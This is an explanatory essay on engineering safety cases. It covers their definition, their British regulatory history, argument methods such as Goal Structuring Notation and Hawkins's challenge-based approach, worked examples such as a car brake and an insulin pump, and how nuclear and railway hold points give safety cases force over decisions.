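# Should safety cases drive engineering decisions or only satisfy regulators?

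## What a safety case is and the two jobs it is asked to do

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The system can be a nuclear reactor, an oil platform, a railway or a hospital infusion pump. Usually the company that builds or runs the system must make the argument, and a regulator examines it and can withhold permission to operate. Britain developed the practice, mostly after disasters, and it is now routine in the country's most dangerous industries.

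Engineers and regulators disagree about what a safety case is for. A company can write one to get a licence. It can also use the writing to find faults in a design while there is still time to fix them. These uses are sometimes compatible, but a company can achieve either one without the other.

### Claim, argument and evidence

The British Ministry of Defence wants a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", in the words of the standard definition that appears in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's online safety manual. Such a case has three parts. A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. Evidence is whatever bears on the claim: test results, calculations, operating records. The argument is the reasoning in between, which explains why this evidence is enough for that claim. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic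 Approach to Safety Case Management*, works through an example about the control system of an industrial press. Cut down to four lines, it goes like this:

- Claim: the logic of the control system is free of faults.
- Argument: the developers looked for ways in which the software could create a hazard, and ruled out each one they identified.
- Narrower claim: the press can close unintentionally after its point of no return only if a component fails.
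- Evidence: a fault tree, which traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and the results of tests aimed at this particular hazard.

With the reasoning laid out, a reader can see which steps to question. This argument depends heavily on the word "identified", because a hazard that nobody thought of would leave all four lines looking fine. Kelly's full version, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language of linked boxes, has a second line of argument: that the system meets all its safety requirements.

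In practice, authors neglect the argument. Kelly, who had reviewed a number of safety cases, describes a common type that has hundreds of pages of fault trees and failure tables but almost nothing on how they relate to the safety objectives, so the reader has to guess. He also insists that a safety case state the setting in which the system will be used, because almost anything is dangerous if people use it the wrong way. As an example, he invites the reader to try arguing that an ordinary house brick is safe.

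The safety case report is separate from the safety case itself. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) defines the report as a summary of the case's arguments and evidence, with a record of progress on the project's planned safety work. In the ASEMS manual, each report is a "snapshot", while the case keeps developing for as long as the system exists. The same distinction applies in English housing. Under *Preparing a safety case report*, the government's guidance for residential buildings of at least seven storeys or 18 metres, the person responsible for the building puts a date or version number on the report and updates it when, for example, building work affects the risks.

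People use the term more loosely than these definitions suggest. *Safety cases*, the June 2026 guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), uses it for all of the documentation. The loose usage matters because, as Kelly points out, a company can have a document called the Safety Case that contains no compelling argument and so is not a safety case.

### Hazards, duty holders and "reasonably practicable"

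A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to harm, such as a large stock of flammable liquid under pressure. The duty holder is the company legally responsible for the safety of the installation. British law gives the company this responsibility on the principle that whoever creates a risk must control it.

The duty holder must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that the money and effort needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, trace this test to a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee. In current practice, some risks are so high that nobody may run the system, and some are so low that they need no further action. In the wide region between them, the duty holder has to weigh cost against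 safety and show its reasoning. British Rail calculated that the costs of fitting automatic train protection across its whole network would far outweigh the benefits, and critics attacked its decision not to do so. Some of these critics reject ALARP outright because they say it treats a preventable accident as acceptable.

ALARP suits goal-setting regulation, in which the law states the safety outcome and the duty holder must show how it will achieve it. Prescriptive regulation states the measures themselves. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), an Australian offshore safety official's paper on the British experience, gives an example of each. The Factories Act 1961 required that "every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", without listing the parts or describing the fence. The power press regulations of 1965 banned anyone from using a press after setting its tools until an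 appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. When the law leaves the means open, the duty holder has to explain in a safety case why the chosen means are good enough.

### Origins

The history of safety cases starts in 1957, when a plutonium production pile at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire and burned for several hours. The first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate followed, as Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* recounts. Under the successor Act of 1965 every nuclear plant needs a licence, and a standard condition is that the operator produce and maintain an adequate safety case. In the chemical industry, a badly executed modification at a plant at Flixborough released several tonnes of cyclohexane in 1974, and the explosion killed 28 people. A committee of experts proposed a strategy for major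 hazards, the Seveso accident in Italy in 1976 prompted a similar European directive, and from 1984 British rules required manufacturers handling dangerous substances to write a safety report on what could go wrong and how they controlled it. Offshore oil came under similar rules only after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988; the Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, dates the offshore safety case regulations from 31 May 1993. Railways followed in 1994, during privatisation, and defence procurement in 1996. Medicine has adopted the idea more recently and less consistently. After more than 56,000 reports of adverse events with infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration brought a version of the safety case into its guidance for that one type of device.

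### Convincing an outsider and finding out

One job of a safety case is to convince somebody outside the project, normally a regulator, that the system is safe enough. Kelly's definition emphasizes this job, since he thinks a safety case exists above all to communicate an argument, "usually to a third party". The other job is to find out, while the design can still change, whether the system is safe.

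According to Sujan and colleagues, Lord Cullen, the judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, thought a safety case should first assure the operating company that it has been systematic and thorough, and only second show regulatory compliance. ONR similarly describes the duty holder as the "owner and prime user" of the case. But a company that assures itself is still persuading someone, and it may be easier to persuade than an inspector. Finding out whether a system is safe requires an inquiry in which the answer could be no.

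Whether a safety case does both jobs can depend on when it is written. If engineers finish the design before handing it to the safety case writers, the writers may still gather sound evidence, arrange it well and satisfy the regulator, but they can do little to change the design. Kelly describes such writers as having to base their argument on the design they are given, and as relying on probability estimates where an earlier start might have let them point to a physical feature that prevents the accident.

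The two jobs also call for different documents. Wilkinson recalls that HSE inspectors at first pressed for great detail, because vague statements are hard to judge and harder to enforce. The documents grew, and the operators' staff found them less useful. At some older nuclear installations, a safety case could consist of thousands of separate documents. Later authors added summaries and electronic versions to make them easier to navigate.

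The opposite failure also happens. Wilkinson mentions well-managed installations with poor safety cases, as well as poor installations whose safety cases made them look better than they were. A design team can think hard about hazards but never write the reasoning down, and some of it is lost by the time someone asks for it. The plant may be fine, but its safety case won't convince anybody.

### Three views of what the effort is worth

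On one view, the safety case is mainly a tool for regulators, and a useful one. According to Hansard (1990), Cullen's findings, as reported to the House of Commons, included a rule that no new offshore installation should start operating until the regulator had accepted its safety case, which gives the regulator considerable leverage. The case also shows inspectors which equipment and procedures matter most, and in the regime Wilkinson describes, an operator that departs from its accepted safety case commits an offence. Sujan and colleagues add a less obvious benefit from the railways. After privatisation split the industry into many companies, the one that controlled the track had to review and approve the train operators' safety cases, which may have forced the companies to cooperate. These benefits can arise without anyone changing a design, but they require a regulator with enough skilled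 people to read safety cases critically, and Sujan and colleagues doubt that every authority has them.

Others hold that a safety case is worth producing only if it shapes the design. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, is close to this position. Haddon-Cave, the judge who investigated the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, told an audience of nuclear engineers that safety cases should be an aid to thinking and never an end in themselves. Kelly gives an example from the Alpha Reduction Plant at the Sellafield nuclear site. The designers there completed a firm proposal before showing it to the safety department, which found hazards so significant that nobody could have written a convincing safety case. They followed the same process for an expensive redesign, and the safety department again found serious problems. On the third attempt,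 the designers included the needs of the safety case in the design requirements and produced a plant whose safety they could defend.

Sellafield is only one plant, and Kelly has the story second-hand; he remarks that few practitioners are prepared to publicise failures of this kind. The late reviews there did find the hazards, twice, though the company lost money and time by starting late. A company under more pressure to finish might have been tempted to argue the problems away. The strict form of the view also has a gap. ONR expects a safety case to produce operating limits, maintenance schedules and training requirements. These govern daily life at plants whose basic design will not change for decades, so a safety case that altered only those would still serve an engineering purpose.

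A more sceptical group would put the effort that goes into safety cases into other safety work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins present this group's reasoning with some sympathy in *Safety Cases*, although they work at the University of York, where much of the method was developed. They call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. They note that some critics would rather have engineers write and follow highly prescriptive standards for each field, and the safety researcher Nancy Leveson has suggested that safety cases may do harm even if they cost nothing. The sceptics can point to airliners, which regulators certify without safety cases and which very rarely crash. They could also cite Wilkinson's example of power presses, where accidents fell dramatically under prescriptive rules, though he gives much of the credit to active inspectors.

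Habli and colleagues reply that hardly any safety activity has good evidence behind it, because the effects are so hard to measure. They would ask where and when safety cases do better than the alternatives, if they do at all. They also observe that the money for a safety case probably comes out of some other safety activity. If so, a safety case that neither helps an inspector nor changes anything on the plant leaves people worse off than if nobody had written it.

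### Signs that engineers are using it

Outsiders can infer some of a design team's thinking from visible signs, and the easiest to check is when the safety case began. A 1996 British defence standard called for projects to start at the earliest possible stage, so that they could deal with hazards "while the opportunities for their exclusion exist". Such a preliminary safety case comes before any detailed design and lists the main hazards, the safety targets and the evidence the team expects to collect. At the other extreme, ONR tells inspectors to look for ALARP arguments that were written after the decisions and "bolted on" at the end. An early date proves little by itself, since a team can file a preliminary safety case and forget about it.

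ONR says that operators, maintainers, supervisors and managers need to use a safety case, and wants them involved in preparing it. According to Haddon-Cave, very few of the RAF personnel at the Nimrod's home base even knew that the aircraft had one. Who writes the safety case also matters, because much of the understanding stays with whoever did the analysis, and an outside consultant takes it away when the contract ends. Since June 2026 ONR has also expected duty holders to be open about any use of artificial intelligence in drafting the text or compiling the arguments.

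The most telling sign that a safety case has influenced engineering decisions is a change to the system that somebody can trace to it. Wilkinson gives several examples. While preparing the safety case for a 1970s oil platform, the operator noticed excessive lengths of pressure relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million on modifications. Another operator put its living quarters on a separate structure at the end of a 70-metre bridge, and based the bridge's length on the predicted consequences of a pipe failure on the main complex. While writing their safety reports, and before HSE had examined them, some onshore chemical companies found that they could keep smaller stocks of hazardous substances.

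Wilkinson picked these examples to show that the system works, and some of the changes might have happened anyway. Still, the examples suggest that the regulator's job and the engineer's job are harder to separate than the three views imply. For example, the operator with the bridge began to rethink its living quarters when it saw that safety case regulations were coming.

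## How an argument can change a design

Writing a safety argument can change a design when the writer needs a claim to be true and cannot yet show that it is. The writer starts with the broad claim that the system is safe enough for its intended use, then breaks it into narrower claims until each can be supported by a piece of evidence. When a claim turns out to have no evidence, the engineers may change the design to make it true or run a test to find out whether it already is. They may also set a rule for the system's operators, or install a monitor that warns them if the claim stops being true. Each of these adds a new requirement to the project. The writer can also hide the lack of evidence with more prose, but this leaves the system and how it is operated unchanged.

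### A car brake, from claim to requirement

In the mid-1990s, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid worked through an example in *Safety Case Development* of developing a computer-aided car brake's design and safety case together. They derived design principles from the top claim, that the brake is safe. These included that the system should tolerate faults and that no single failure should lead to a hazard.

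They then chose a design in which three programs each calculate how hard to brake. The simplest follows the pedal and treats all the wheels alike, the second adds anti-lock braking based on the load on each axle, and the most sophisticated gives every wheel its own anti-lock control. A monitor uses the most sophisticated result available, so it uses the simplest program only if the other two produce no result.

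Further down, the argument needed a claim that the team had dealt with every hazard or justified accepting it, so the team had to find the hazards. They took the 11 data flows in the design and asked what would happen if each one was missing, unwanted, early or late, or if it carried a wrong value that the system could or could not detect. That made 66 questions and turned up seven hazards. One of them was braking out of proportion to what the driver asked for. The team drew a fault tree for it and reduced the tree to the smallest combinations of failures that would be enough:

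- The axle-based program sends a wrong value.
- The wheel-by-wheel program sends a wrong value.
- Both of those programs send nothing, and the simple program then goes wrong because of corrupted memory, a failed data bus, a bad sensor or an error in its own algorithm.

A wrong value from either anti-lock program is a single failure that leads directly to a hazard, which violates a principle near the top of the team's argument. The team therefore added a requirement that both programs "fail silent", sending nothing when they cannot send a correct value. The system would then depend on the simple program whenever both were silent, so the team required high integrity from it and chose triple modular redundancy, in which three copies run in parallel and two can outvote a faulty third.

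Wilson and colleagues warn that their brake is an illustration, not a definitive design. But it shows every step from a broad claim to a specific requirement, and at that stage the redesign required only adding some boxes to a diagram.

### Toulmin's model and Kelly's six steps

Most safety arguments cannot prove their conclusions, only make them probable. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces their structure to Stephen Toulmin, who set out the parts of such arguments in the 1950s. Wilson and colleagues mention a control system with two separate channels, or lanes, which makes a convenient example. In Toulmin's terms, an argument for it could look like this:

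- Data: the failure rate of each lane.
- Claim: the system will hardly ever lose both lanes at once.
- Warrant (the reason why the data support the claim): the lanes fail independently, so the chance of losing both is the product of the two separate chances.
- Backing (the support for the warrant): an analysis of events that could disable both lanes together.
- Rebuttal (a circumstance in which the claim would be false): the lanes share a power supply, and it fails.
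- Qualifier (the strength of the claim): "hardly ever", or preferably a number.

Suppose each of two redundant lanes fails on one mission in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both lanes fail on one mission in a million. If the lanes share a power supply that fails on one mission in 10,000, the real failure rate is about a hundred times higher, even though the figures for the lanes were correct. An engineer who has to write down the warrant, that the lanes fail independently, has a reason to ask about the power supply, and can easily specify two supplies if nobody has built anything yet.

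Kelly's method for building an argument in Goal Structuring Notation has six steps, which Hawkins summarises:

1. State the claim.
2. Define its terms and the setting in which it holds.
3. Choose a strategy for supporting it.
4. State what the strategy relies on, including any assumptions.
5. Carry out the strategy. This usually produces narrower claims, and each of them goes back to step 1.
6. When a claim is narrow enough, point to the evidence for it.

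Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has separate symbols for claims, strategies, context and evidence, and a mark for any claim that still needs support, so a design team can quickly see where the argument is unfinished. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* advises new projects to draw their diagrams early, though it accepts safety cases in other formats. In 2003 Kelly listed the avionics of the Eurofighter, the controls of Rolls-Royce's Trent engines and London's Jubilee Line extension among the uses of GSN. The main benefit that companies reported was that everyone involved understood the argument better and agreed on an approach sooner, which is valuable but falls well short of changing a design.

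The six steps are still in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), the current reference for the notation. They lead a writer efficiently from a claim to its support, but none is devoted to Toulmin's rebuttals, so a writer can complete all six without looking for a reason the claim might be false.

### Hawkins's six stages

Hawkins published his method in February 2025 to fill this gap. He wants to counter three bad habits: looking only for favourable evidence, writing the safety case after the system is finished, and treating it as paperwork. Haddon-Cave and Nancy Leveson had both complained of much the same things. In Hawkins's view the existing notations are good enough, and what needs to improve is the way people use them. His method has six stages:

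1. Develop the risk argument by one level, using Kelly's steps.
2. Look for challenges to what is now on the page.
3. Choose a response to each challenge.
4. Carry out the responses, then go back to stage 1 for the next level.
5. Have people who did not write the safety case review it.
6. Monitor the system in service, and update the safety case when something casts doubt on it.

The main difference from Kelly's method is that the team pauses after every level. Hawkins treats the output of stage 1 as a proposal for how to support a claim, and the team must challenge that proposal before building on it.

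He also divides the safety case into three linked arguments. The risk argument covers the system itself and may contain only what plays a direct part in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. A confidence argument gives reasons to trust some piece of the risk argument, for example that competent people did an analysis with reliable tools. An operational argument covers what people must do once the system is in use. If the designers assume a failure rate that depends on servicing a component on schedule, they can say so in the risk argument and link it to an operational argument about maintenance, where the operators will find it. Hawkins says authors usually mix all this material, which makes the argument long and rambling and hides the part about risk.

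A challenge in stage 2 can either rebut a claim, by giving a reason to think it is false, or undercut it, by attacking the link between the claim and its support. In Hawkins's example, a team claims to have identified every threat to its system on the grounds that it held a structured brainstorm. Pointing to a threat missing from the team's list would rebut the claim. Saying that brainstorming is a poor way to find threats would undercut it. The list might still be complete, but the team would have given no good reason to believe so. In practice, a rebuttal often gives engineers something specific to fix, while an undercutting challenge is more likely to send them back for better evidence. Either kind of challenge can fail, for instance if the missing threat is unrealistic where the system will operate.

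Hawkins wants the people writing the safety case to raise these challenges themselves. If they leave this to a reviewer at the end, they have little reason to think about how their argument could be wrong, and the safety case will probably just describe the existing design. They should include realistic challenges even when there is no evidence for them yet, and leave out trivial ones.

Stage 3 offers five possible responses:

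- Rebut the challenge, by showing that it is wrong or irrelevant.
- Change the system or the risk argument.
- Add a confidence argument, if the challenge is about uncertainty.
- Add an operational argument, if the claim depends on what people do in service.
- Set up monitoring, so that evidence against the claim will come to light.

Of these, only a change to the system is sure to alter the design. Operational arguments and monitoring affect how people use and oversee the system, though a monitor may also be equipment that engineers have to build in. A rebuttal or a confidence argument normally adds to the document without changing the system. The option of change is also ambiguous, since it covers revising the argument as well as redesigning the product. Hawkins describes a case in which the design would change. The argument relies on a safeguard, a challenge shows that the safeguard is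 not viable in this system, and the engineers have to find another. He concedes that ordinary development might have led to the same change.

### The infusion pump

Hawkins demonstrates the method on a pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. Such pumps are a reasonable subject because the US Food and Drug Administration received nearly 17,000 reports of adverse events related to them in the three years to September 2009, according to *Insulin Pump Software Certification*.

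The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and Hawkins first defines each term. The pump is the one in the design document, routine use means use according to the user's guide, and adequately safe means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The hazard log, the project's running list of hazards, has three entries: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Each hazard has its own claim that the team has adequately addressed the risk.

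Stage 2 produces four potential challenges, and also one piece of counter-evidence, which comes from experience with earlier pumps.

| Challenge | Response | What changes outside the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | Confidence argument about the engineers' qualifications, independent review and document control | Nothing |
| Somebody may modify the pump and make it unsafe | Rebuttal: tests before release show that the pump is tamper-proof | Nothing, because the design already prevents it |
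| Hospital staff may use the pump in an unplanned way | Operational argument | Users get a manual and training, and auditors check how they use the pump |
| The hazard log may be incomplete | Confidence argument about the search for hazards, and an operational argument with monitoring | Users get a way to report new hazards |
| Patients can have an allergic reaction to the pump's materials, and the log omits this hazard | Updated hazard log and a fourth claim, that the team has adequately addressed this risk | Nothing yet |

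None of the five responses in this round physically changes the pump. Two change how people use it or report problems with it, and the other three change only the safety case and its records.

The allergic reaction is the most likely of the five to change the pump itself, but the worked example stops just before that point. Correcting the hazard log doesn't protect patients from the reaction, and the new claim still has no support. Under Hawkins's method, the team must find that support in later rounds. It could test the existing material, choose a different one, or warn doctors not to give the pump to people with the allergy. These options differ a lot in how well they protect patients. Because Hawkins defined "adequately safe" by the ALARP test, the team could settle for the warning only if it showed that the cost of a safer material would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

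The allergy also casts doubt on the confidence argument for the hazard log. That argument relies on qualified people having carried out a rigorous search, but the search missed a hazard already known from earlier pumps. In the example, the team adds the missing hazard and leaves the confidence argument unchanged. A persistent challenger would attack that argument next and ask what else the search had missed.

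Hawkins would keep a record of defeated challenges, hidden from the main diagram but available on request, so that later readers can see what the team considered. The independent review in stage 5 can follow any round, and he suggests timing it to project milestones. Outside reviewers are particularly useful for bringing in evidence from other systems. In stage 6, operators may have to restrict or stop using a system while somebody works out how new evidence affects the safety case.

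All of this is still a proposal. Hawkins leaves it to future work to try the method on larger examples and see whether other people can apply it.

### Choosing a design with its argument in mind

People wanted to build a system and its argument together long before Hawkins's paper. In *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1998) complain of safety cases treated as a "bolt-on" accessory to a finished system. Their main example of the consequences is the computerised reactor protection system at Darlington in Canada. Assessing its software took around 50 person-years, probably more than writing it had taken, and the delay to the reactor's start-up cost many millions of dollars in lost income.

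The proposed remedy is "design for assessment", in which engineers sketch several candidate designs, each with a preliminary safety case, and compare the pairs. A candidate has to perform its safety functions at an acceptable cost and come with a credible safety argument. The engineers then break the requirements down layer by layer. For example, a security requirement leads to password checks and an isolated network, and a requirement for reliable hardware leads to self-diagnosis and voting between redundant channels. If a subcontractor builds a subsystem, the contract can require a safety case for it.

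A safety argument can influence a design before anyone has found a specific gap in the argument, because engineers avoid designs that would be hard to defend. Bishop and Bloomfield recommend simple designs and components with a known record. This advice is sensible, but it favours the designs that are easiest to argue for. A novel design might be safer than an established one and still be rejected because nobody has collected the evidence yet.

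*Assurance Based Development of Critical Systems* (Graydon, Knight and Strunk, 2007) applies similar thinking to software. Developers write the assurance argument alongside the program and use the claims about each component to decide how to build it. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification says, is expensive, so they use it only on the components whose claims need it. *Software Process Synthesis in Assurance Based Development* (Graydon and Knight, 2009) adds a "success argument", which explains why the developers believe the project will meet its goals, including its deadline and budget.

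The University of Virginia group tried this on the control software for a prototype artificial heart pump. Magnetic bearings suspend the pump's rotor, and the software has to adjust them 5,000 times a second and fail no more than once in a billion hours. In *Practical Limits on Software Dependability*, Graydon, Knight and Yin later searched the finished argument for weaknesses. Of its 348 elements, 336 assumed that the requirements given to the software team were correct. If the pump's designers had specified the wrong behaviour, almost none of the argument would have revealed the mistake. The team had also planned thorough tests but lacked the resources to complete them, so for the study it proceeded as if the software had passed.

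The search did lead to some suggested changes to the software. Verification tools could not fully check its floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to handle decimal numbers. *What Goes Wrong With Software Development And Why?* (Knight, 2011) lists a switch to the simpler fixed-point arithmetic as one possible remedy. As in the brake example, looking for the weak point in an argument led to a proposal for the engineers.

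### Redesigns on real projects

Few published accounts describe a real system that changed because its argument had a gap, partly because companies often treat their safety cases as confidential. The best example is still the Alpha Reduction Plant at Sellafield, where only the third redesign was acceptable. Kelly retells the story from a 1996 symposium paper, "Safety as a Design Tool" by R. J. Cullen (not the Piper Alpha judge), but doesn't say what the hazards were, when the redesigns happened or how much they cost. The story fits what the method predicts, but the safety department might well have found the same hazards without trying to write an argument.

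A much better documented project had a different outcome. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) wrote an argument for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, from its own beams. If a beam starts to stray, the system diverts it into a large block of graphite. They worked from public documents, years after CERN had built the machine, and the argument took 91.9 working days. For comparison, they put the cost of the protection system itself at about $200 million.

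The argument had 506 elements, and 105 of them were doubts about whether some part of the system would work. Three senior CERN experts reviewed the doubts and dismissed only one as irrelevant. For ten of the others, the twelve public papers and reports did not describe the problem and its remedy in any detail. Viger and colleagues regard this as a sign that the exercise was useful, but it is a modest one, because the people who run the machine may already have known about those ten doubts.

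The review led to corrections in the argument, but Viger and colleagues report no change to the collider. They aimed to record why CERN's engineers had trusted the design, partly to preserve that knowledge after the engineers retired, and not to change the collider. They note that an argument written during development can inform design decisions, but they wrote theirs too late to test that.

### What the argument adds to hazard analysis

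A fault tree revealed the dangerous single failures in the brake example, and experience with earlier pumps revealed the allergy in the pump example. A sceptic could reasonably say that engineers would get the same benefit from doing their hazard analysis properly and skipping the argument. Viger and colleagues themselves say that an argument should bring together the results of fault trees and similar techniques, not replace them.

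Engineers can use the argument to check whether the separate analyses fit together. Each technique covers only one aspect of safety, and Wilson and colleagues had seen surprising inconsistencies between the analyses in real safety cases. In the two-lane control system, for example, the reliability calculation for each lane may be perfect, but only the argument that combines them depends on the lanes failing independently. Making that argument therefore makes the need for another analysis obvious.

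In the collider's safety argument, for example, one claim was that absorbers in the beam-dumping system, which shield the machine if a dump goes wrong, would safely take up any stray particles. This is true of a normal beam but may not be true of one with abnormal density, which the absorbers can't control. Whoever wrote this part of the argument couldn't resolve the doubt alone, because the answer lay in another subsystem, which monitors the beam. The team found six such links between the four main branches of its argument, all while trying to answer doubts. Without the monitoring, the doubt would have pointed to a missing requirement in a place where two groups of engineers might each have assumed that the other was responsible.

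An argument can also help when something changes. If it records the assumption behind a claim, engineers who learn that the assumption is false can trace which other claims may no longer hold. Wilson and colleagues say that without this record, engineers tend to redo more work than necessary.

These are good reasons to write an argument as well as a hazard analysis, at least for a system with several interacting parts. For a simple device the advantage could be small. None of these studies compared separate teams designing the same system, one with an argument and one with hazard analysis alone, so nobody can say how many design changes the argument contributes.

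### Where the method breaks down

The most obvious mistake is to start the safety argument late. Kelly says that in extreme cases companies had to throw away finished products and develop them again because they couldn't construct a satisfactory argument. The defence standards he cites specify a preliminary safety case once the requirements are settled, an interim one after the initial design, and an operational one just before the system enters service. *Building a Preliminary Safety Case*, by Kelly, Bate and colleagues, presents this phasing as a way to manage the risk that certification poses to a project, so it has a commercial motive too. Starting late also makes design changes more expensive. Choosing a different plastic for the pump changes one line in an early specification, but after production begins it means new tooling and repeated tests, so a warning in the manual may look more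 attractive.

The harm from vague claims is harder to notice. One claim in the collider argument is that a subsystem will pass on the signal to dump the beam in less than 100 microseconds. Engineers can time that and will know if the subsystem is too slow. Kelly's own sketch for a car braking system includes the claim that the system follows "best practice", and he remarks that somebody may have to define the term later. Until they do, almost any evidence will seem to support the claim, so nobody will notice a gap.

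In Hawkins's method, the people who raise the challenges also choose the responses, which is a weakness because some responses take far more work than others. A confidence argument takes a few days to write, while a change to the product can take months. Authors under pressure could log dozens of challenges and answer each with a paragraph about qualified staff and thorough reviews, producing an impressive record of self-criticism without changing the system. The independent review might catch this if the reviewers check whether the system changed as well as whether each challenge has an answer.

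Finally, the author of a safety case may have no say over the design. In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) report that practitioners said the arguments helped them communicate and manage safety issues. However, one of the main difficulties was that the work was poorly integrated with the rest of the development process. An author in that position can rebut challenges and write confidence arguments, but needs someone else's agreement for anything that costs money. For example, the author of the pump's safety case can add a claim about allergic reactions to the diagram, but only the person in charge of the design can order a different plastic.

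## How a safety case gains power over a decision

The people who write a safety case seldom control the design or the budget. They gain some control if the project has to stop at a certain point until somebody accepts their argument. Engineers call this a hold point, and it works only if the person judging the argument can realistically reject it.

British nuclear sites, railway signalling projects and the driverless truck company Aurora all use safety cases this way, but different people judge them. A nuclear operator answers to a state regulator that can shut its plant. A signalling supplier has to satisfy an independent assessor and usually a national authority too. Aurora's own senior managers decided when its trucks could go out without drivers. The three also differ in what happens when somebody wants to improve the system after approval and may have to get the argument accepted again.

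### Nuclear sites

The operator of a British nuclear site works under 36 standard conditions, set out in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017). Condition 14 makes the operator responsible for producing and assessing safety cases, from design to decommissioning. An operator that follows standard industry advice keeps that responsibility and must still justify the arguments in its own cases, according to *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases*, a British nuclear industry guide from the Safety Directors Forum.

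Some of the judging happens inside the company. Every operator must have a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including at least one who is independent of its operations, and ONR can require that particular documents go to the committee. The committee only advises, but ONR receives a full record of each meeting within 14 days, and an operator that intends to reject the committee's advice must tell ONR and explain why.

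ONR then chooses where to be the judge itself. The licence conditions allow it to stop:

- the construction of new plant
- a design change to plant under construction, before any stage of the work
- the start of operation after commissioning
- a modification or experiment on existing plant
- the restart of a plant after a planned maintenance shutdown
- any plant, operation or process on the site that is already running

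Many of these powers apply only "where ONR so specifies", so inspectors can concentrate on the riskiest steps and leave the rest to the operator's own procedures. ONR creates a hold point by formally instructing the operator not to continue with an activity without written consent.

The safety case influences decisions because ONR wants to see it before giving consent. For a new plant, ONR describes a typical series of cases: a preliminary one during early design, one before construction, one or more before commissioning, and another for operation. Each should be adequate before the project moves on. Before construction, for instance, ONR wants confidence that the building's structure will perform its safety functions and that the layout does not rule out safe operation. Both are much cheaper to change during design than after the plant is built.

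An operator can still go on to the next stage with unresolved issues if it justifies doing so and has a plan to resolve them. This is sensible, since nobody can finish every test before building anything, but an operator can also use the plan to put off awkward work. ONR warns its inspectors about shortfalls that the operator could readily fix but has deferred to an action plan with uncertain dates.

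A nuclear safety case also governs daily operation. Under condition 23 it must identify the limits that safety depends on, and these become operating rules that the operator must follow at all times. Suppose a case includes the claim that the fuel will stay intact in normal running and foreseeable faults, and this claim depends on the coolant staying below a certain temperature. That limit becomes an operating rule, and the shift staff must obey it even if they never read the safety case. Once ONR has formally approved a rule, the operator can't change it without ONR's approval.

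A safety case can only guide decisions if staff can find the rules in it. ONR's symptoms of a poor safety case include requirements scattered through the text and technical language that its users can't follow. ONR suggests that whoever wrote such a case may not have involved the users or tested whether they could use it. In 2014 the industry issued its own guide to writing a usable safety case, with the slogan "right first time". The slogan, which ONR also used in its guidance to inspectors, makes sense because an inadequate case can delay a reactor.

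The software assessment at Darlington in Canada, under a different regulator, did exactly that, but a delay is not the same as a safer design. The Alpha Reduction Plant at Sellafield is a better example of a safety case changing a plant. There, the refusal came from the company's own safety department, not from a regulator.

When an operator wants to change an existing plant, it must classify the change by its significance for safety. In principle it can then give a minor repair light checks and save the full review for changes that could cause an accident. Under the licence, modifications include repairs, replacements and alterations to the safety case itself.

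Condition 15 also makes the operator review its safety cases periodically, even when it plans no changes. ONR normally expects a full review at least every ten years, including ageing equipment, operating experience and newer standards. The operator has a plan ready about two years before it submits the review, and may still be finishing the resulting work three years afterwards. If it can't justify running the plant until the next review, it needs a strategy for shutting down safely by an earlier date. ONR also gives operators a reason to be candid, because it tells inspectors that formal enforcement should normally be unnecessary if the review is open and sets out remedies for the shortfalls it finds.

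Ten years is a long time to wait for a small improvement, and ONR says operators should not delay obviously beneficial ones while they plan the rest.

### Railways

When Britain privatised its railways in the 1990s, train operators needed Railtrack, the company that owned the track, to accept their safety cases, while the Health and Safety Executive judged Railtrack's own. This gave the operators' cases force, because a train company couldn't operate without access to the track. But Railtrack had a conflict of interest, since it earned its income by charging the same companies for that access.

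In October 1999, two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London, killing 31 people. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, also led the inquiry into this collision. ONR still cites his view from that inquiry that a safety case regime should get people to think hard about how to make accidents less likely. HSE took over assessing train operators' safety cases at the end of 2000, but a company can get a document accepted without that kind of thinking, whoever assesses it.

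In 2006, new regulations replaced the railway safety case with a safety certificate for train operators and a safety authorisation for track companies. To get either, a company has to show that it has a sound safety management system, meaning standing arrangements for controlling risk. The regulator therefore shifted its attention from a particular argument to how the company manages safety in general.

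Signalling engineers still write safety cases because the European railway standard EN 50126 calls for them. The supplier writes the case, an independent safety assessor examines it, and it then usually goes to the national safety authority. Trains can't run on a new signalling system until the approvals come through.

In *Misuse of safety cases*, a 2019 conference paper, Weits and Stanghellini complain that approval freezes the system. They worked for Movares, an engineering consultancy, and Alstom, a maker of trains and signalling, and had been involved in the safety management of several large projects. Any change after approval invalidates the safety case unless the supplier goes through assessment again or shows that the change is insignificant. In practice it is hard to tell which changes are insignificant, so the cautious choice is to leave the approved version alone. The format makes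 changes harder still, because most safety cases are Word documents full of references to particular versions of drawings, software and test reports, and somebody has to check them all again after a change.

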